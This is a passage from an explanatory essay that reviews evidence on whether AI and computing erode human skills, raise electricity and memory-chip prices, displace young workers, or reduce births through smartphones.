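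The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss of skill. The AI did not measurably help the experienced doctors, and some participants found its sound signal disturbing, so the experienced doctors may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The trial was also small for detecting such a loss. By a rough calculation from its margin of error, the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen from 28 per cent to about 23, which is nearly as bad as in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had about two years of practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, in one case only 14.

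Other research suggests no loss of skill, or even a gain. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection held steady over three years with AI in use, and those already good at it improved faster. This study has the same problem, that people improve with time anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later did better on measures of quality than trainees who learned without it. The study used past records from only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

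### Whether learners acquire the skill at all

AI could weaken the skills of a doctor who has found adenomas for twenty years, but it could harm a pupil who has never solved an equation only by interfering with learning. The evidence on learning is stronger because researchers can randomly assign who gets the AI.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the largest of these trials. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school took part in four ninety-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. Some students practised mathematics alone, others used a version of ChatGPT that would answer anything, and a third group used a version set up as a tutor, which gave hints but not the answer.

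The students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those who worked alone, but scored 17 per cent worse on a later test without it, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Those with the tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did as well on the test as those who worked alone. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students tried to use the chatbot as a "crutch". The later title adds "without guardrails", a fair change because the harm largely disappeared when the chatbot stopped giving answers.

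The tutor prevented the harm but did not make students better at math, despite their high practice scores. Anyone who ranked the groups' math skills by their work with AI would have got the order wrong. The trial covered only a small part of one school year, so we can't tell from it whether the students who fell behind caught up later.

Professionals can also learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15 per cent of the marks, though the paper gives the gap as 17 per cent. That group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, because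 some spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions.

The gap was widest in questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into three errors in a typical session, compared with one for those using AI, and had to understand each error to get past it. The AWS engineers needed a similar skill when their automation failed in a way nobody had planned for.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and grouped them by approach. Twelve people let it write or repair most of their code, and their groups averaged between 24 and 39 per cent on the quiz. Another twelve asked for explanations, or asked about the ideas and then worked out the code themselves, and their groups averaged between 65 and 86 per cent. The highest-scoring group had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood, but it included only two people. Participants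 chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions.

The experiment lasted about an hour and the participants had no job that depended on learning Trio, but its trial runs are still informative. In an early one, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, after stricter warnings, about a quarter of participants still did. They may have just wanted to finish quickly, so this need not mean that they were unable to work alone. But it suggests that it would be hard to maintain a skill by asking people to practise it voluntarily.

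Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that both effects appeared after only 10 to 15 minutes with AI. They gave adults a series of fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, and then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In their first experiment, the group given AI solved 57 per cent of those three problems, compared with 74 per cent for the group that had worked alone. The AI group also skipped 20 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for the other group.

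Much of that gap may have come from a design flaw that Liu and colleagues point out. They excluded anyone who did not solve at least three of the earlier problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost more of its weaker members. A second experiment tested everyone before the AI appeared, which makes its results a better guide. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with 71 per cent for the group with AI against 77 for the group without it, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Liu and colleagues report the same general pattern in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

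About three-fifths of the AI users in the second experiment said that they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had the AI. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because the kinds of people who chose each approach must have differed, even though their scores at the start were similar. People who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89 per cent, well above the 77 per cent of people who were never offered it, and having a chatbot they didn't use surely didn't make them better at fractions.

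These adults had learned fractions long before, and a quarter of an hour is very unlikely to have erased that knowledge. More likely explanations are that the others had just practised on a dozen problems, or that losing the AI so abruptly was irritating. Liu and colleagues emphasise the loss of persistence, which would matter a great deal if it built up over years of use, but their experiments were too short to show whether it does.

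*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Participants asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Again, those who asked may have been the people who found the puzzles hard.

The evidence over longer periods is more mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and checks their practice records for signs that AI was doing the work. Among most users, stronger signs were associated with slower growth in skill. This association did not appear among users on the rosters of the leading student contests, and some newer contestants who moved further towards this style of practice did better in contests that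 ban AI. The study's explanation is that having to qualify without AI admits people who use it to learn and excludes those who use it to avoid learning. If so, an occasional examination without AI may protect a skill better than a ban would, although these records can't establish causation.

Nobody yet has good evidence about how AI affects skills across whole populations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, notes that the largest datasets on how people use AI contain millions of observations but don't record what anyone learned, while the experiments that do record learning have about a thousand participants at most. So far, there is fairly good evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill when it gives them the answers, but the evidence that it makes people lose skills they already have comes mainly from a study of 19 doctors in Poland.

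### Learned and inherited dependence

None of these losses is genetic. If a programmer never learns to find errors, their children are still born just as able to learn the skill. A country whose schools dropped arithmetic could have numerate school-leavers again about a dozen years after reinstating it, provided that it still had teachers or decent textbooks. Jeon's amoebae, by contrast, could not recover once they had gone too long without their bacteria.

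People could in principle come to depend on AI genetically. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, considers what might happen if AI took over more mental tasks, such as noticing that a car needs new brakes and getting it to a garage. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and a baby's large head makes birth more dangerous. If people no longer needed some of their mental abilities, natural selection might reduce them, and an arrangement that at first helped both people and AI would leave people more dependent.

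He expects this to be very slow, and says that it "could take thousands of generations" to change the proportions of the genes very much. His reason is that variants for traits such as a small brain are usually rare and recessive, meaning that they have an effect only in people who inherit two copies. He does not calculate the time, but a standard formula from population genetics shows why it would be so long. If *q* is the variant's share of all copies of the gene, and people with two copies leave a fraction *s* more surviving children than everyone else, the share rises in each generation by about

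$$\Delta q \approx s\,q^2(1-q).$$

If *q* is 0.01, only one person in 10,000 has two copies of the variant, so selection favours very few people. If *s* is also 0.01, the variant would need about 5,000 generations, or 125,000 years at 25 years per generation, to go from 1 per cent to 2 per cent.

The estimate depends heavily on the variant being recessive. If a single copy gave the same advantage, the doubling would take about 70 generations, or less than 2,000 years. Many differences between people also seem to come from many common variants with small effects, and selection can act on those before any rare one has spread. "Thousands of generations" is therefore a reasonable guess for the case Sherwin describes, but it may be too long for others.

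However, the selection he describes may not be happening. Even if AI makes part of the brain unnecessary, selection would shrink that part only if people with less of it had more surviving children. Where food is plentiful, the energy a brain uses has little effect on how many children survive, and caesarean sections have made large heads less dangerous. Even in the ocean bacterium in the Black Queen hypothesis, which did benefit from losing a gene, the change could take up to about 45,000 generations to spread. That many human generations would take more than a million years.

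Learned dependence can grow much faster than this. If a hospital stopped teaching new doctors to examine patients without AI, the last doctors who had done so would retire in about forty years. Their replacements could still learn the skill from old textbooks and practice, but they might examine their first patients less well.

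## Whether computing reduces people's resources, work or numbers

If computing systems were competing with people, they would be using up something scarce and leaving people with less of it. A hospital whose new doctors have never examined a patient without AI depends on it, but the doctors have not lost anything to it. The scarce things people are most likely to lose are electricity, memory chips and jobs. If the competition threatened people's lives, it should also affect how long they live or how many children they have.

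### How much electricity computing uses

Data centres, which house most large computing systems, used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 100,000 American homes use in a year. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives the figure for 2025 and a projection for 2030.

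| Year | Data centres' electricity | Share of world use |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 TWh | about 1.5% |
| 2025 | 485 TWh | about 1.7% |
| 2030 (projected) | 950 TWh | about 3% |

The share for 2025 is calculated from growth rates. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17 per cent more electricity that year, while total demand grew by 3 per cent. The energy AI needs for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people keep giving it more tasks, including tasks that use much more energy, such as making videos.

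If data centres used 3 per cent of the world's electricity, there would be plenty left for everyone else. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* earlier projected that their use would grow by about 15 per cent a year until 2030, more than four times as fast as all other use, which would also grow. Local shortages can still occur, because power lines have limited capacity and data centres cluster together. Data centres use about 4.5 per cent of the electricity in the United States and more than 20 per cent in Virginia.

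### Why a data centre can raise or lower bills

A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity prices, depending on how much the power company has to spend on new equipment. Suppose the company spends $100 million a year on its power stations and lines. It sells a billion kilowatt-hours, each of which takes 4 cents' worth of fuel, so it has to charge 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours. If the existing equipment can cope, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls from 10 cents to 8. Even if fuel rises to 4.5 cents because less efficient power stations have to run, the price falls to 12.5 cents. But if the company has to spend another $50 million a year on new power stations and lines, and splits the cost evenly among all customers, the fixed cost rises to 12 cents and everybody pays 16.5 cents.

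Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) find in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that data centres lowered American household electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Simply comparing states could mislead, because companies may build where they expect electricity to stay cheap. The researchers therefore use a 1947 plan for interstate highways. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which tend to follow highways, so states with more planned highway have attracted more data centres for a reason that has little to do with today's electricity prices. By this method, doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowered household prices by 3.5 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 12.1 per cent. The effect was about half as large in data from 2019 onwards.

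A weakness of the method is that states with a lot of highway are usually big and may also have cheap wind power or gas. Watten and colleagues adjust for population, economic output and region, but this may not remove the whole difference. They also warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse the result, since their argument depends on new supply being cheap to add.

Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci (2026), in *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices*, find that data centres have raised electricity prices since the AI boom began. They match data centres to the areas each power company serves, and use the fibre network from before the boom to predict where new ones would go. Ten more data centres raise prices by 13 per cent, and a single very large one raises them by 4 per cent. Households pay more of the increase than businesses do. The effect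 may be smaller where the power company is a nonprofit, where there is surplus electricity, or where customers can choose their supplier.

Both studies rely on the location of fibre, so their results probably conflict for another reason. Watten and colleagues compare whole states and stop in 2024, while Scalera and colleagues focus on local areas during the boom. A grid that had spare capacity in 2018 may have used it up since, as in the power company example.

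Other causes of high electricity prices make the effect of data centres harder to see. Household prices rose faster than inflation in 27 states between 2019 and 2025 and more slowly in 23, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a review partly funded by Google's charitable arm. In California, where prices rose most, wildfire costs alone add roughly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Virginia has far more data centres, but its prices rose by about the national average up to 2024. In 2025, however, household prices across the country rose more than twice as fast as inflation, after roughly matching it for six years.

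The way regulators set electricity prices can also hide a data centre's effect on its neighbours' bills. A Rutgers study (2026) looked for higher bills in the ZIP codes around data centres and found effects that were "weak, mixed, and small in magnitude". One reason is that regulators usually set household rates for a power company's whole territory, so a family next door to a data centre pays the same rate as one fifty miles away. The researchers also tested whether costs had spread to the same company's other customers, and did not find that they had.

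### Paying for data centres that do not exist yet

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, including Virginia. PJM holds auctions to set what it pays owners of power stations to keep them available in a future year. The market's independent monitor, quoted by Utility Dive, attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four main auctions, or 46 per cent, to data centres. In the first seven months of 2026, these charges added about one cent per kilowatt-hour to the wholesale price, which is what companies supplying households pay.

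Most of that money may be for unbuilt data centres. In an earlier report, the same monitor calculated that power companies' forecasts of future data centres had raised auction prices by 61 per cent, while existing or firmly committed data centres had raised them by only 4 per cent, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). Households can therefore pay for a shortage before the expected data centres use any electricity, and they would have paid for nothing if those data centres were never built.

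The consultancy E3 attributes about half of an earlier jump in PJM's auction price to growing demand, and the rest to causes such as power station closures and changes in market rules. It found no evidence that households in Virginia had subsidised data centres in the past. The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, publicised E3's report, and the Ohio manufacturers publicised the monitor's. Both groups chose findings that suited them, since data centres want to avoid blame for high prices and factories want cheaper electricity. Both findings can still be true, because E3's concerns the past and the monitor's concerns payments for the future.

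Egan (2026) explains in *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs* that the payments go to electricity generators. Much of what households lose therefore goes to power station owners, who would gain just as much if the new demand came from aluminium smelters.

A shortage of electricity would be more dangerous than a high price. PJM's auctions fell short of its reserve target by 210 megawatts for the year beginning in 2026 and by about 6,520 megawatts for the following year, according to Utility Dive. The second shortfall is about 4 per cent of peak demand in the summer of 2026, which *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026) puts at 156,000 megawatts. Reserves cover breakdowns and heatwaves, so missing the target makes blackouts more likely but not certain. If electricity ran short on a very hot day, people's lives could depend on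 whether the grid operator cut off homes or data centres first.

### Who gets the electricity in Texas

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen on the Texas grid if companies built all 371 data-centre projects in the paper's sample by 2030. The projects would need 38.9 gigawatts almost constantly, on a grid where summer demand now ranges from 35 to 85 gigawatts. In the main scenario, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, so a family using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $16.40 more each month.

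About two-thirds of the increase comes from the wholesale market, where the most expensive power station the grid needs sets the price for all the others. A large new customer therefore raises the price that existing customers pay. If existing customers buy 1,000 units at $40 each and a data centre's demand pushes the price to $44, they pay $4,000 more for the same electricity.

The location of a data centre matters as much as its size. In Zhou and colleagues' model, adding five gigawatts of demand near Houston without building anything else leaves the grid 34.5 gigawatt-hours short over the season. Adding the same demand at Childress, a small town in north-west Texas, leaves it 18,700 gigawatt-hours short, more than 500 times as much, because the lines to Childress cannot carry enough power. Building gas power stations beside the data centres would reduce the increase in household electricity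 prices from 1.64 cents to 0.92.

If data centres did not share the cost of transmission, the household increase would rise to 1.87 cents. All these figures depend on the announced projects going ahead. If only three-quarters of the demand appeared, the part of the increase due to wholesale prices would be about a third smaller.

By August 2026, customers had asked to connect another 474 gigawatts of demand to the Texas grid, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect and paused new approvals until it was complete. The requests came to about five times the state's current peak demand, so the projects could not all have gone ahead soon even without the pause. Developers had to disclose their demand for electricity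 and water, any public subsidies, and who owned the project. The order did not affect existing data centres or forbid construction. State officials expected the pause to delay 250 to 300 projects for several months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’*.

In Korinek's model, machines crowd people out only once the machines, or the people running them, control the scarce resource. In Texas, an elected official could still restrict access to electricity. Webb (2026), in *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, calls Governor Abbott's order a striking reversal and notes that he was up for re-election in November. Politicians may therefore protect households from competition for electricity even if households can't outbid technology companies. A 2025 state law had already required the largest electricity users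 to disclose their plans and accept cuts in their supply.

The order soon became milder. The state's regulator later let ERCOT keep processing applications during the audit, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. That could be a sensible way to avoid needless delay, or a sign of how much influence developers have. Either way, the dispute was among humans, involving voters, politicians and companies.

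The people who live near a data centre do not all have the same interests either. Data centres raised employment, incomes and house prices in American counties between 1995 and 2020, but also electricity prices, according to the research library Altiorem's summary of *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026). An electrician who owns a house may gain both income and property value, while a retired tenant pays more for electricity and perhaps for rent.

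### Memory chips

Phones, laptops and AI servers all need DRAM, the memory that holds what a computer is working on. AI servers also use a faster kind called high-bandwidth memory, and manufacturers cannot quickly expand production of both. IDC (2025), a market research firm, reported that demand from AI data centres had outstripped supply and that the effects on phones and computers could last well into 2027.

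Prices rose fast. SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) reports that another research firm, TrendForce, expected manufacturers to charge 45 to 50 per cent more for ordinary DRAM in the last quarter of 2025. EMSNow reports that TrendForce forecast a further rise of 90 to 95 per cent for the following quarter. If both forecasts were right, the price nearly tripled in six months. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a smaller rise of 13 to 18 per cent for July to September, partly because phone and computer makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford.

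That is what we would expect if companies building AI servers were outbidding other buyers for a scarce resource. TrendForce also lowered its forecasts for 2026 production, from 0.1 per cent growth to a 2 per cent fall for smartphones, and from 1.7 per cent growth to a 2.4 per cent fall for notebook computers. The price rise affected cheap phones first, so poorer customers probably lost the most. Some of them badly need a phone, for instance to use their bank, and may have to buy one at almost any price.

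But phones and laptops are computing systems too, so the memory shortage makes some computers compete with others for parts. People who want to buy the computers that lose out are worse off, while customers who use AI and memory manufacturers gain. Manufacturers' total revenue from DRAM rose by 29.4 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, to $53.6 billion, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). High prices also give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, so memory is likely to be a limiting resource for some years but not permanently.

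### Young workers and AI

The strongest evidence that AI is already replacing workers concerns Americans at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of workers up to June 2026. They compare occupations that are highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI can do many of their tasks, with occupations that are less exposed.

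The researchers find no sign that AI is displacing workers across the whole economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations is 19 per cent below what it would be had it kept pace with employment in the others. More experienced workers show no comparable gap. They first reported the gap among young workers in August 2025, and it has widened steadily since.

A gap of 19 per cent compares employment in the exposed occupations with employment in the others, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of these young people lost their jobs. For example, if employment fell from 100 to 89 in the exposed occupations and rose from 100 to 110 in the others, the gap would be about 19 per cent, because 89 is about 19 per cent less than 110. Nearly half of that gap would come from growth in the other occupations. Employment can also fall without dismissals, if firms hire fewer beginners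 to replace the workers who leave or grow older.

Critics have suggested other causes. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The most developed alternative is remote work, which might make firms reluctant to hire beginners because it is hard to train someone who is not in the office.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, test AI and remote work together as explanations for changes in early-career hiring. Using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025, they compare how much this hiring changed in occupations, regions and firms that were more or less exposed to each. AI appears to reduce early-career hiring when they examine it alone. When they include remote work, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often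 too small to distinguish from zero.

The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because many jobs that AI can do, such as writing software, can also be done from home. The comparison therefore depends heavily on jobs that fit only one of these descriptions. A hotel receptionist does many tasks that AI could handle but has to be at the desk, while a psychotherapist can see patients by video but is probably harder to replace. If hiring of beginners fell among psychotherapists but not among hotel receptionists, remote work would be the better explanation. Such jobs are in the minority, and researchers have to estimate exposure to AI from descriptions of tasks, so imprecise estimates could make the effect of AI look smaller than it is.

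The timing is also evidence against AI as the original cause of the decline in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says the decline seems to have begun about six months before ChatGPT was released. Employ America notes that even in September 2023, only 3.7 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Employers could have cut back in anticipation of AI, but they are unlikely to have done so before most of them had heard of it.

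Studies of recent graduates reach similar conclusions. According to OPB, the New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire them for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain their rising unemployment. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, even though they are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Temple University (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who finds that new workers earn less in occupations exposed to remote work but finds no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

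These results make it doubtful that AI started the decline, but they do not explain why the gap among young workers kept growing up to June 2026, long after the main shift to remote work. The Stanford researchers also measure how many people have jobs, whereas Lambert and Schindler measure hiring, so their results could differ without either being wrong. Remote work may have started the trend and AI may have added to it later. Payroll records from the next few years should help settle this, especially records for jobs that must be done in person.

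### What a lost job takes away

Even if AI caused the entire gap, a young programmer who cannot find work has lost income and some experience, not a contest for survival. She can look for other work, live with her parents or claim benefits, though some people have none of these options and long unemployment can damage anyone's health. She also decides for herself whether to have children, whereas people decided whether to breed the horses that tractors replaced.

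When software replaces her, the money that paid her salary goes to other people, not to the software. Her employer keeps some of it and pays some to an AI company, and customers may get lower prices. Her experienced colleagues may also gain if AI makes their knowledge more useful. This is a conflict of interest among people, and those who own AI or can use it well have an advantage over those who have only beginners' skills to sell.

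Firms may eventually suffer too from hiring fewer beginners. If they hire few in 2026, they will find few people with ten years' experience in 2036, unless AI can do that work by then. Each firm has little reason to train people its rivals can hire away, so all of them could end up short of skilled workers and more dependent on AI. Young people would miss out on learning, as the students and programmers in the experiments did, but in this case because they were never hired.

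### Population and lifespan

The human population and life expectancy have both grown as computing has spread. The world had about 2.5 billion people in 1950, when there were only a handful of computers, and now has more than 8 billion. Average life expectancy has risen from under 50 years to over 70 in that time. Computers do not account for most of these gains, since vaccines, antibiotics, clean water and better harvests also saved many lives. But if computing systems have been competing with people for the means of survival, they have not yet reduced the number of people alive.

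World population could keep rising for a while even if computing were already doing harm, because children born decades ago are still alive. A change would appear sooner in the number of births. Women worldwide now have, on average, fewer than half as many children as they did in 1950. Much of that fall came before ordinary people had computers, and population growth was already slowing by the 1970s, so computing cannot be the main cause of the whole decline. It could, though, explain part of the more recent fall in rich countries.

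### Whether smartphones reduce births

The number of births per thousand American women of childbearing age has fallen by 22 per cent since 2007, when Apple launched the iPhone. A severe recession began in the same year, so the timing alone proves little. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) uses a better test. Until 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on the AT&T network, which covered some places much better than others. If the phone reduced births, they should have fallen more where AT&T had good coverage.

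The television station KRDO reports that the birth rate among women in their twenties fell by 15 per cent in counties with broad access to the iPhone and by 10 per cent in those with limited access. Among women in their thirties, it fell slightly where access was broad and rose elsewhere. Myers and Hooper estimate in ProMarket (2026) that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5 to 8 per cent among women aged 15 to 19, and by 3.2 to 6.6 per cent among those aged 20 to 24. They calculate that the phone accounts for between 33 and 52 per cent of the national decline from 2007 to 2011.

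Myers and Hooper repeated the analysis with the Verizon and Sprint networks, which were also strong but had no iPhone, to check whether births would have fallen anyway in places with good phone coverage. Good coverage from those companies made no difference to births until the companies had smartphones, after which births began to fall in their areas too. This makes the recession a much less likely cause, because a recession that hit well-connected places hardest should have reduced births in Verizon's and Sprint's areas from the start.

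A phone might have this effect by leading young people to spend less time together in person, watch more pornography and have less sex. National surveys are consistent with these changes, which makes the explanation more plausible, but they cannot establish that the iPhone caused them.

This is fairly strong evidence that smartphones reduced births in one country over four years, but weaker evidence of how large the effect was. AT&T's coverage could still have followed some local difference that Verizon's and Sprint's did not. To get from counties to the whole country, Myers and Hooper also have to assume that places with poor coverage show what would have happened everywhere without the iPhone. But people in those places could read about the phone, visit friends who had one or be affected by changing fashions. The study is a working paper from June 2026, and its estimate of a third to a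 half applies to the fall up to 2011. It does not estimate how much of the decline since then is due to phones, or whether they have had the same effect in Japan or Nigeria.

In the growth equation, fewer births because of phones would lower *b*, and medical computing that keeps people alive would raise it. Nobody has measured the combined effect. But the iPhone study is the closest thing here to direct evidence that a computing system reduces human numbers. The scarce resource may be time, because couples who spend an evening on their phones have less of it to spend with each other.

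The companies that sell phones and advertising, not the phones themselves, benefit from the couple's evening, because these companies earn more when people spend longer looking at a screen. The couple may gain too. Many of the births that no longer happen would have been unintended, and some would have been to teenagers, so fewer births can mean that more women are living as they want to. Other people may have wanted children and found it harder to meet a partner. The first is a benefit and the second is a serious loss, but birth rates alone cannot distinguish between them.

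Low birth rates can greatly reduce a population without killing anyone. American women now have roughly 1.6 children each on average, and about 2.1 would keep numbers steady. At 1.6, each generation is about a quarter smaller than the one before, apart from migration, and after ten generations, or about 300 years, the population would be 7 per cent of its original size. The rate is unlikely to stay the same for that long. Some families have many children even though they own phones, and if their children tend to do the same, whether because of genes or upbringing, such families will make up a growing share of the population. Natural selection would then act on phone users, favouring those whom phones distract least from having children.
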